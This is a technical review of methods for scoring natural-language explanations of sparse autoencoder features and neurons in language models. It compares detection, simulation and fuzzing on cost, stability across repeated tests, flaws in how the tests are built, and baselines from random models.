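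| Variation in active values | Right about every token | Right about contexts, 8 tokens active in each positive | Right about contexts, 1 token active in each positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = m/2 | 80% | 20% | 2.5% |
| s = m | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

For a feature that fires on single words, even perfect detection leaves nearly all of the token-level variance unexplained. The argument supports replacing each token's activation strength with yes or no, but not replacing tokens with whole contexts. It does apply to contexts if each one has a single value, such as its highest activation. Under the same assumptions, a perfect yes-or-no judgement of the contexts would then explain 50 to 80 percent of the variance in that value.

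### How much of a simulation score comes from knowing the context?

Identifying the right context also raises a simulation score. In the example above, a simulator might predict 5 for every token of the sentence about retreat and 0 for every token about pizzas. These predictions don't show which word activates the feature, but their correlation over the ten tokens is 0.33, well above the −0.11 of the simulator that picked "retreat".

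Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint from October 2026, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of knowledge:

r = r_w·√(1 − η²)·√(1 − η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂.

The first term is the within-sequence part (this report calls a sequence a context). Here r_w is the correlation between the real and predicted activations, each measured relative to its own average in the context. It measures how well the simulator predicts which tokens in a context are more active than others. The second term is the between-sequence part, where r_b is the correlation between the contexts' average real and average predicted activations. The weights depend on η², the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between the contexts' averages, and on η̂², the same share for the predictions.

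The table applies the formula to the two contexts of the example.

| Prediction | Within contexts | Between contexts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for "retreat" | −0.22 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 5 for every token of the first context | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 9 for "to" | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Chen applied the formula to 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, using OpenAI's contexts and GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4's average simulation score was 0.160. Chen also calculated the score of an oracle, an imaginary predictor that gives every token the true average activation of its context. The oracle averaged 0.288, even though it predicts the same activation for every token in a context.

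A real simulator could not copy the oracle, because the oracle uses the activations that the simulator is supposed to predict. A cruder rule, which needs much less information, predicts 1 for every token in the five strongest contexts and 0 for every token in the others. A judge of whole contexts would give the same answers if it could pick out those five perfectly. This rule averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons, so a simulator could have beaten GPT-4's published scores by judging contexts well, without distinguishing between the tokens in each context. The result does not show that GPT-4 relied on such a shortcut, because Chen chose the rule after looking at the data and GPT-4 did not know which contexts were the strongest.

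A better simulation score can therefore come mainly from better judgements about contexts. Chen also tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Jev averaged 0.197 on the same neurons, and about three-quarters of its lead over GPT-4 came from the between-sequence part. Its score fell to 0.017 when it was given explanations of other neurons, so it was using the explanations to recognise the contexts.

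The balance between the within-context and between-context parts can be very different on other tests. Chen also scored Jev on 49 sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, using activating and random contexts of 64 tokens each. Jev scored 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within contexts and 0.045 from between them. The oracle scored 0.166. These contexts did not have to contain the strongest activations, which may be one reason the differences between contexts contributed less to the score. The formula holds for any simulation score, but these sizes for the two parts come from one preprint, which tested a set of neurons and one autoencoder.

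### What each method costs

Simulation is much more expensive than detection. OpenAI's summary of its work lists the amount of computing as one of the method's limitations. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring with 100 contexts per feature, at 2024 prices. The numbers in brackets are input tokens that a provider could store and reuse between calls, but the costs assume no reuse.

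| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 (11,900) | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 (87,500) | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 (451,000) | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

With Llama, simulation costs 6 times as much as detection using the all-at-once method and 32 times as much using the token-by-token method. Reusing stored text would narrow the gap, since detection needs about 5,100 new input tokens per feature and the two simulation methods need 17,400 and 45,900. The token-by-token method would still produce nearly 200 times as much output as detection.

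The choice of model can widen the cost gap further. Paulo and colleagues found that the same explanations got similar detection scores from Llama and Claude but higher simulation scores from Claude, so they suggest that the fair comparison is between detection with Llama and simulation with Claude. If Claude has to work token by token, simulation costs more than 370 times as much as detection with Llama.

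Simulation is also slower. When EleutherAI ran both methods with Llama 3 70B on one graphics card in 2024, five contexts took about 4 seconds with detection and 74 seconds with simulation. The difference was partly due to the tool that forced the simulator to produce valid output.

Prices have changed since 2024, but detection still needs fewer answers from the model than simulation does. At Jev's 2026 prices, Chen estimates that detection on 100 contexts for each of 100,000 features would cost $58, compared with $931 for simulation with two activation levels and $2,222 with ten.

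Because simulation takes a lot of compute, researchers usually test each explanation on little text. OpenAI's simulation test uses ten contexts per neuron, or 640 tokens in total, whereas a detection test with 200 contexts of 32 tokens covers 6,400. Some of the disagreement between published detection and simulation scores may therefore come from chance error in the smaller simulation tests.

### How closely the scores agree

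In a third test, called fuzzing, researchers mark some of the tokens in each context, either those that activate the feature or others chosen at random. The scorer reads the explanation and says whether the marked tokens fit it.

Paulo and colleagues used several methods to score the same 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. Llama was the scorer for detection, fuzzing and simulation. The table shows the rank correlations between methods, which are 1 if two methods put the explanations in the same order. The last row comes from a smaller set of explanations that people rated.

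| Compared with | Detection | Fuzzing | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | – | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |
| Embedding score | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Surprisal score | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Human ratings | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Detection agrees much better with embedding and surprisal scoring, which also classify whole contexts, than with simulation. Fuzzing agrees about equally with detection and simulation. One would expect this pattern if detection and simulation measure different abilities, one about contexts and the other about tokens. Their low correlation of 0.44 probably doesn't come from the choice of text, because Paulo and colleagues describe a single set of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts for these scores.

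A weak simulator explains some of the disagreement between detection and simulation scores. On a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama with Claude as the simulator raised the correlation between detection and simulation from 0.31 to 0.38. It also raised the correlation between fuzzing and simulation from 0.69 to 0.75, so detection still agreed with simulation much less than fuzzing did.

EleutherAI had reported a more reassuring Pearson correlation of 0.61 in 2024, but it was between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores. That average can hide a much lower correlation for detection alone. In the later data, the Pearson correlations with simulation were 0.46 for detection and 0.74 for fuzzing, and an equally weighted average of the two scores would correlate with simulation at about 0.64.

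People rated 81 explanations against a total of 700 contexts, with at least five contexts for each explanation. They chose among four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". The correlation with these ratings was 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing. With only 81 explanations, the 95 percent range for a correlation of 0.59 is roughly 0.43 to 0.72, which includes fuzzing's 0.69. The top rating also refers to tokens, which may favour methods that test them. These results give no reason to prefer simulation to detection as a stand-in for human judgement, and only weak reason to prefer fuzzing to either.

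### What explanations with conflicting scores get wrong

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The feature is active on "is needed" in a sentence about the web-shop software Magento and on "is" in "this is technically correct syntax".

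With these words marked, the scorer correctly classified them as fitting the explanation. Without the marks, it rejected both contexts and accepted others where the feature was inactive, such as a passage about how preventing larger problems "is better in the long run". Linking verbs appear in a large share of English sentences, and the explanation doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Detection exposed this omission but fuzzing didn't, probably because random marks usually fall on words that are not linking verbs, so the scorer could reject them easily.

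Another explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. It describes web addresses that contain query parameters, the part after a question mark that carries a request to the site. A fuzzing scorer only has to check whether the marks are on a web address, but the simulator has to predict which pieces of the address activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues do not give a detection score for this feature. It would probably be high if few of the other contexts contained such addresses, but it would not show that the explanation is vague about which tokens activate the feature.

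A third explanation, about verbs and other words that indicate movement or progression, scored 0.04 on simulation but 0.74 on embedding scoring. In a passage about a business with three months "to close down", the simulator predicted activity on "waited" and on a later "to", but missed the real activation in "to close down". As in the five-token example, it chose the wrong tokens in a context that does activate the feature. The embedding model did better because most of the activating contexts mention motion.

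Simulation can also succeed where a test of whole contexts fails. One feature is active on the word "plus", and its explanation describes logical operators and conjunctions at length, including ones for addition. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in several sentences, and the explanation's simulation score was 0.73. Its embedding score was 0.43, because a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus" installation and construction costs has little in common with that description. A detection scorer might avoid this mistake, since it can look for a particular word instead of comparing overall meanings.

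Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, with fuzzing to test the tokens and detection to test the contexts. They estimate that fuzzing costs about 15 percent more than detection, so running both is still far cheaper than simulation.

How well fuzzing isolates knowledge of tokens depends on whether the wrong marks are in contexts that activate the feature. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, every context activated the feature, and the researchers marked the wrong tokens in two of every seven contexts. The scorer could not use the context to find the answer, and it mostly failed to reject the wrong marks. In the version Neuronpedia describes, the random marks are in contexts that do not activate the feature. A scorer can then ignore the marks and reject a context because its subject is wrong, which makes fuzzing more like detection.

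### Features with one activation for the whole context

Some features have no activations on individual tokens to predict. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight language model, on passages of 32 to 512 tokens from the Pile, averages the model's activations over all the tokens in each passage, and trains autoencoders on these averages. Each feature therefore has one activation for the whole passage. One autoencoder learns to rebuild the average, another to predict the average of a neighbouring passage, and a third to do both. The aim is to find features that follow the meaning of a passage across different wordings.

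Simulation makes little sense for a feature with one activation per passage. A researcher could assign that activation to every token, but there would be no differences within a passage to predict, so the score would depend only on differences between passages. Standard fuzzing doesn't work either, because there are no active tokens to mark. Detection suits such a feature because it requires only a yes-or-no answer about the whole passage.

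Wang and colleagues use a test of this kind. For each of 1,000 explanations per autoencoder, a language model judges four active and four inactive contexts of 128 tokens. If r⁺ is the share of active contexts it accepts and r⁻ is the share of inactive contexts it rejects, the explanation's score is

2·r⁺·r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻),

or 0 if both shares are 0. This is the harmonic mean of the two shares that balanced accuracy averages in the ordinary way. Accepting everything scores 0 here instead of 0.50, so the two measures are not interchangeable. With four contexts of each kind, the result for a single feature is also very coarse.

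The same test can compare these autoencoders with ordinary ones if researchers first turn an ordinary feature's token activations into one value per context, as Wang and colleagues do. However, the test may be harder for ordinary features. If any value above zero counts as active, an ordinary feature that fires on one word makes the whole 128-token context a positive example, and the judge has to notice that word. A feature computed from the average of the whole passage is more likely to reflect its general subject, which is easier to recognise.

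## How much does the score change when the test is repeated or set up differently?

A second detection test of the same explanation rarely gives exactly the same score. The new test uses different contexts, and the explainer, the scorer or the source of the text may have changed too. These changes affect the scores of individual features much more than averages over many features.

### Chance in the choice of contexts

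If a scorer correctly classifies a share p of the contexts a test could include, and the test uses n of them, the score's standard error (its typical deviation due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows the standard error for p = 0.8.

| Contexts in the test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
| 70 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.03 |

Errors of this size make small tests unreliable for ranking individual features. Suppose the scorer's true accuracy is 0.75 for one feature and 0.85 for another. With 14 contexts each, the worse feature gets the higher score 18 percent of the time, and the two tie another 15 percent of the time. With 200 contexts each, the worse feature gets the higher score less than 1 percent of the time. These errors mostly cancel out in an average over many features, as in SAEBench.

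A scorer can also respond differently to the same contexts. When Chen sent identical inputs to the commercial model Jev twice, fewer than 10 percent of its token-by-token predictions were exactly the same. But the differences were tiny, and the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.99. Variation this small would change a yes-or-no answer only if the scorer rated both answers almost equally likely.

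### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a team at ETH Zürich repeated the whole procedure while changing one part of it. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They made four kinds of change:

- **Corpus:** They took contexts from the Pile, C4 (a collection of web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code.
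- **Draw:** They drew ten contexts at random from a feature's 100 strongest, five times over, and had the explainer write a new explanation each time.
- **Explainer:** They used either Gemini Flash, a fast Google model, or GPT-4o mini.
- **Paraphrase:** They scored each explanation along with three paraphrases of it.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. A standard detection test had 20 contexts (ten positives and ten random negatives), a tenth of the number Paulo and colleagues used.

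The team measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²(between) / [σ²(between) + σ²(within)]

Here σ²(between) is the variance between features, and σ²(within) is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. The ICC is 1 if each feature's score stays the same every time the test is repeated. It is about 0 if repeated scores of one feature are no more alike than scores of different features, and an estimate can fall slightly below 0. The team follows a convention that rates values below 0.50 as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 as good, and higher values as excellent.

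The team compared detection with simulation, fuzzing and purity. To measure purity, a model rates how clearly each context expresses the explanation. The score is higher when the contexts that fit the explanation also have the strongest activations. Each table cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
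| Draw | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest of the four scoring methods overall, with the highest or second-highest ICC in every comparison. Its mean score also varied little across the five draws on Pythia, from 0.61 to 0.63, while the mean simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52.

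The comparison with simulation may not apply to OpenAI's method. The study describes its simulation score as token-level, but its prompt calls for only one activation per text from the model.

### How much of the instability is sampling error?

The ICC can be low because scores moved a lot, or because all the features score about the same, so that even small changes reorder them. If s is the standard deviation of the scores across features, a feature's score typically changes by about s × √(1 − ICC). The table applies this formula to detection, again with Pythia first. For Apertus, the spread across corpora is based on the Pile and C4.

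| What changed | Spread across features (s) | ICC | Typical change in a feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Draw | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Paraphrase | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.05 / 0.04 |

A new draw changed a feature's score by about 0.05, or one verdict out of 20. Paraphrasing changed scores almost as much, but its ICC is far higher, mainly because the scores in the paraphrase experiment were two to three times as spread out.

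Sampling error could explain all of the instability across draws. The average score in that experiment was about 0.6. With ten contexts of each kind, and if the verdicts were independent, the standard error would be between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on how the mistakes divide between positives and negatives. The score changed by less than that, perhaps because some draws shared contexts or because the scorer tended to accept a similar number of contexts each time.

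Sampling error may not have been the only cause, because the explanation also changed with each draw. For one Apertus feature, the explainer wrote "Biographical information, often including names" after one draw and "Specific names or titles followed by a brief description" after another. The detection scores were 0.60 and 0.50, a difference of two verdicts. For a Pythia feature that responds to algebra, all five explanations were nearly identical and the detection score was 0.65 every time.

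If the instability is all sampling error, larger tests should reduce it. With m times as many contexts, the ICC would rise to

m × ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

A test with 200 contexts instead of 20 would have an ICC of about 0.68 on Pythia and 0.43 on Apertus. The second value would still be poor because the scores of Apertus's features differed so little.

The high ICC for paraphrases, 0.93, shows that the scorer is not very sensitive to wording, but it does not show that the features would keep their ranking on new contexts. The team scored every version of an explanation on the same contexts, so a feature that happened to get easy contexts got them each time. The ICC counts this luck as a lasting difference between features.

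### Top-ranked features change more than averages

Across the four corpora, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The features with the highest scores changed much more. The study reports the overlap between top-ten lists as a multiple of the overlap expected by chance, which converts to roughly these numbers of shared features:

| What changed | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
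| Corpus | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Draw | 1 of 10 | Fewer than 1 of 10 |
| Paraphrase | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Someone who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study could therefore get almost entirely different ones after a new draw. Ties make this worse. With ten contexts of each kind, only 21 scores are possible, so many of the roughly 240 Pythia features in the draw experiment must have had the same score. Which tied features make the top ten may depend on something arbitrary, such as their order in a file.

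The team recommends repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting differences between scores. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.50 or the overlap between top lists is less than twice what chance would give. Detection's ICC is below 0.50 on both models. Comparing the explanations across draws does not show whether the scores are stable, because the explanations remained very similar even when scores changed.

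### Do these choices matter more than the autoencoder?

The ETH team also compared three autoencoder architectures and estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores. For detection, the percentages were:

| Source of variation | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60 | 46 |
| Draw | 20 | 17 |
| Explainer | 11 | 9 |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 13 |
| Architecture | 1 | 15 |

The study's main text gives the architecture's share on Apertus as 11 percent instead of 15, but with either figure the other four choices together contribute far more. The team concludes that researchers who use only one corpus and one draw can't confidently attribute a difference in scores to the architecture.

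That conclusion is stronger for individual features than for averages. Different architectures learn different features, so the team could only compare their overall scores. For the other choices, they could follow the same feature from one condition to the next, and much of the movement they found cancels out in an average. A researcher comparing autoencoders usually wants to know how far the average moves:

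| What changed | Range of mean detection scores, Pythia | Range of mean detection scores, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 0.611–0.629 | 0.599–0.604 |
| Explainer | 0.637–0.643 | 0.617–0.623 |
| Paraphrase | 0.660–0.671 | 0.698–0.703 |
| Architecture | 0.657–0.678 | 0.618–0.700 |

On Pythia, scores differed about as much between architectures as between draws. On Apertus, scores differed by 0.08 between architectures, far more than between draws, explainers or paraphrases.

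Even this larger gap is hard to interpret, because the same Apertus autoencoder averaged 0.617 in the explainer experiment and 0.703 in the paraphrase experiment. Both scores were measured on the Pile with Gemini Flash as explainer and scorer. The experiments used different random samples of features, but with about 250 features in each, chance alone is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Some other difference in the set-up probably contributed, and it could also affect the comparison between architectures.

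### When another corpus changes the feature's behaviour

The ETH team points out that a feature may be specific to one kind of text, so a different score on another corpus is not always an error. They describe a Pythia feature that the explainer linked to bacteria and infections on the Pile, but to computer viruses on GitHub code. Both explanations may be correct for their corpus, and a test on only one corpus would miss part of what the feature does.

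The team argues that specialisation can't explain all of the instability, because scores also varied between the Pile and C4, both general collections of text. But changing the corpus also changes the contexts, so sampling error affects this comparison too. To separate the two causes, a researcher could draw several tests from each corpus and see whether scores differ more between corpora than within them.

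The corpus also determines which features a researcher can test. Of the Pythia features in the corpus experiment, 258 were active in the Pile sample, but only 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample and 190 in all four samples. Averages from two corpora may therefore describe different sets of features unless the researcher keeps only the features active in both.

### Changing the explainer or the scorer

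Paulo and colleagues also varied their settings, mostly on their test set of more than 500 features. The table gives the median detection scores.

| Setting | Options and median scores |
|---|---|
| Source of text | RedPajama-v2 0.74, the Pile 0.76 |
| Contexts shown to the explainer | 10: 0.71, 20: 0.72, 40: 0.74, 60: 0.73 |
| Explainer | Llama 8B 0.70, Llama 70B 0.74, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.75, a person 0.74 |
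| Scorer | Llama 8B 0.70, Llama 70B 0.74, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.72 |

No setting moved the median by more than 0.05. The human explanations covered only 100 features, so their median is less certain than the others.

The scorers all judged the same explanations, so the explanations can't account for the differences in their scores. The smallest model gave the lowest median, which would make sense if it makes more mistakes when applying an explanation. But the score does not simply rise with the scorer's ability, since Llama 70B had a slightly higher median than Claude, the more expensive model. The middle half of Claude's scores was also more spread out, from 0.58 to 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for Llama 70B.

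Two scorers can have similar medians and still disagree about individual features. One could score one feature 0.60 and another 0.85 while the other scorer does the reverse, and their medians could still be the same. The ETH study used only Gemini Flash as its scorer, so it can't show whether different scorers agree about individual features.

Some groups of features may also be more sensitive to the choice of models than these medians suggest. The GPT-2 features whose AUROC rose when Delisle and Tan swapped their explainer and scorer are one example, although the swap also changed the explanations.

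Paulo and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the gaps between newer models could be larger or smaller. A researcher who switches scorers can measure the effect by running the old and new scorers on the same explanations and contexts, then comparing the scores for each feature.

### Clues in the way a test is built

A score can also be too high because the test contains clues to some of the answers. Chen looked for such clues in several public pipelines and found them in fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens. Neuronpedia's stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features use contexts of 17 tokens, nearly always with the strongest activation in the middle, so the middle token is usually marked in positives but rarely in negatives.

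Chen tried a rule that accepts a context whenever its middle token is marked, without reading the explanation or the text. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models that scored the same tests. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in negative contexts were placed at random, the rule would still score 0.88.

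Delphi's fuzzing test has a similar problem. The version Chen examined marks the 25th of the 32 tokens in every negative, but in only 4 percent of positives. A rule that rejects every context with that token marked also reached 0.98.

These results show that a high fuzzing score is possible without an explanation, but not that language models get their scores this way. In the few Neuronpedia contexts where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake. Chen does not settle whether the models use another clue, the number of marked tokens.

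Detection contexts are unmarked, so they give the scorer no equivalent clue, and a rule based on marks can't do better than chance. SAEBench also centres its 21-token contexts on the strongest activation, but every context has a middle token, and the scorer isn't told whether the feature is active on it. The scorer has to tell positives from negatives using the text alone.

Detection scores can be less reliable if the explainer has already seen some of the test contexts. Chen found that Delphi had given the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. The software selects both sets at random, but it starts the random-number generator from the same value each time, so the selections overlap. Chen added this check after the planned analyses. It concerns a later version of Delphi than the one Paulo and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that their results have the same flaw.

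Including positives that the explainer has already seen probably has a modest effect on a typical score. In a test with 50 positives and 50 negatives, a scorer that accepts 68 percent of positives and rejects 92 percent of negatives has an accuracy of 0.80. If the explainer has seen ten of the positives and the scorer accepts all ten, while accepting the rest at the same 68 percent rate, its accuracy rises to 0.83. This increase is about as large as the differences between scorers in the table above. Because every feature has the same overlap, averaging over more features doesn't remove the bias.

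The overlap may have been much greater in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. The study describes its test contexts as held out, but in its standard set-up the explainer reads a feature's ten strongest contexts, and the detection test also uses the ten strongest as its positives. If these are the same ten, the explainer has seen every positive in the test.

A researcher can prevent this by removing the explainer's contexts before choosing the test set, but doing so requires more text. A feature must be active in at least 20 contexts to supply ten for the explainer and ten for the test. In the ETH team's sample of 10,000 contexts from the Pile, 115 of the 258 active Pythia features had fewer than ten such contexts.

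## What does a high or low detection score show about an explanation?

To interpret a detection score of, for example, 0.74, a researcher needs to know what a useless explanation would score on the same test and what explanations of other features usually score.

### Typical scores and baselines

Paulo and colleagues provide both kinds of comparison. All the scores in the table come from balanced tests, so guessing would score 0.50.

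| What the researchers scored | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.53 | 0.50–0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.53 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.57 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 |
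| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.70 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.64–0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features, residual stream | 0.83 | 0.68–0.85 |

The MLP is the part of each layer that contains the neurons, and the residual stream is the running total that each layer adds its output to.

The scores of random explanations vary more than chance error can explain. If the scorer guessed on 200 contexts, the middle half of the scores would run from about 0.48 to 0.52. The actual range is wider, which suggests that some random explanations partly fit the feature by accident, as a vague description of formal prose might. A score of 0.60 is weak evidence for an explanation, since a quarter of random ones score above 0.58. A score of 0.74 is much stronger evidence, because only about 1 percent of random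 explanations would reach it if their scores follow a bell curve.

A later study found similar values for language-specific features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for features of Llama 3.2 1B that respond mainly to one of 15 languages, and found 540, with a median detection score of 0.75. Averaged over detection and fuzzing, precision was 0.85 but recall only 0.64.

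Andrylie and colleagues call these features interpretable because their median scores fall within the range that Paulo and colleagues report. Scores in that range show that the explanations are about as accurate as those of other features, but the explanations can still leave out something important. For example, the published explanations for two English-specific features don't mention English. One describes fragments of conversation and narrative, and the other describes structural elements of formal writing.

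### Features of a random language model can score well

An accurate explanation may describe a feature that has little to do with what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, investigated this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

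| Version | Difference from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Step 0 | Has the weights from before training |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Has random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, but keeps the trained vectors that represent each token |
| Control | Keeps the trained weights, but gets a new random vector each time a token occurs |

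They trained autoencoders on each version and used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 features from each autoencoder. Their main results use fuzzing, and an appendix repeats the comparison with detection. In both tests, the trained model and the three random versions had similar ROC curves. On the largest model, these four versions had overlapping fuzzing results, while the control was near chance. Random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models got larger.

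This is consistent with the score of 0.54 for an untrained autoencoder because the two experiments randomised different things. Paulo and colleagues applied a random autoencoder to a trained language model. The autoencoder's features are arbitrary directions, so there is no reason for any of them to match a describable property of the text. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on random language models. A trained autoencoder can capture patterns in the activations even if the language model has learned nothing.

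Such patterns exist because a random model still treats the same word consistently. Suppose the model's input is x = Dz, where z says how strongly a few properties are present and D contains a direction for each property. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

A random network's output keeps the same few properties as its input but represents them with new directions, which an autoencoder can learn. For example, one feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responds to the word "papers", and the explainer correctly linked it to that word. The control gives "papers" a different vector each time, so the word no longer has a consistent direction. Toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

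They did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If p(v) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token v in the explainer's examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v).

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature responds to only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. Features of the random models mostly had low entropy, and those with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still scored well, as one would expect of features for more abstract concepts.

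These results do not count against the explanation of any single feature. If a feature responds only to "papers", "the word papers" is a correct explanation and deserves a high score. But a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same evaluation on a randomised model, which would show how much of the average comes from patterns that do not depend on training. They tested only Pythia models, so that share could differ in other models.

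A poor autoencoder can also have an average score close to a better one's. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained a very small autoencoder that kept only four features active per token. It was clearly worse than the standard autoencoder at reconstructing the activations, but the explanations of its features scored about as well.

Some evidence suggests that features with high detection scores matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the random starting point. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Features that reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs had higher detection scores than those that reappeared in at most 5 percent, and 4.5 times as many of them had perfect scores. Removing the reproducible features also damaged the model's predictions far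 more, even when the researchers removed four times as many of the others. This connection holds for groups of features, but with only 14 contexts per test, a perfect score for one feature is weak evidence that it would reappear.

### One explanation can fit many features

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that an explanation can be accurate without identifying a particular feature. He examined 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had explained by hand for an earlier project. They used only 235 different explanations, and 82 percent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. The most common explanation, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in many layers.

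McCann measures how much uncertainty remains about which feature someone means after reading its explanation. If n(a) features share explanation a, and there are N features in total, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

Σ [n(a) / N] × log₂ n(a).

This comes to 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes 0.93 bits, about a third of the total.

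Detection scoring can't reveal that two features share an explanation, because each test covers only one feature. The score depends only on the explanation and on which test contexts activate the feature. If two features have the same explanation and are active on the same test contexts, they get the same score, apart from any randomness in the scorer's answers. Even if both scores are perfect, someone who reads that a model uses "a plural-noun feature" won't know which of the two it is.

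The argument is weaker when features share an explanation but are active on different text. According to their notes, some of the "plural nouns" features respond in algebra or scientific writing. For a feature limited to algebra, "plural nouns" is too broad. A detection test can show this because many random contexts contain plural nouns but no algebra. For rarer patterns, the test would need harder negatives.

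McCann proposes a discrimination score to test whether an explanation separates a feature from similar ones:

1. Find the k features whose activity overlaps most with that of the feature under test.
2. For each of these neighbours, draw m pairs of contexts. In each pair, one context activates only the feature under test, and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. Ask the scorer how likely each context is to activate the feature under test, given its explanation.
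4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the higher probability to the context that activates the feature under test.

An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so with yes-or-no answers such an explanation would score well below 0.5 unless ties counted as half. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test has 64 contexts, fewer than the 200 in a detection test by Paulo and colleagues. The method doesn't work for two features that are active on exactly the same contexts, because no context activates only one of them. Telling those apart requires other information, such as their layers or their effects on the model's output.

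His less demanding proposal is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This seems too crude. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009, far below the 0.51 of a random explanation with unique wording. Rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" for one feature would also remove that feature's penalty without making the explanation more informative.

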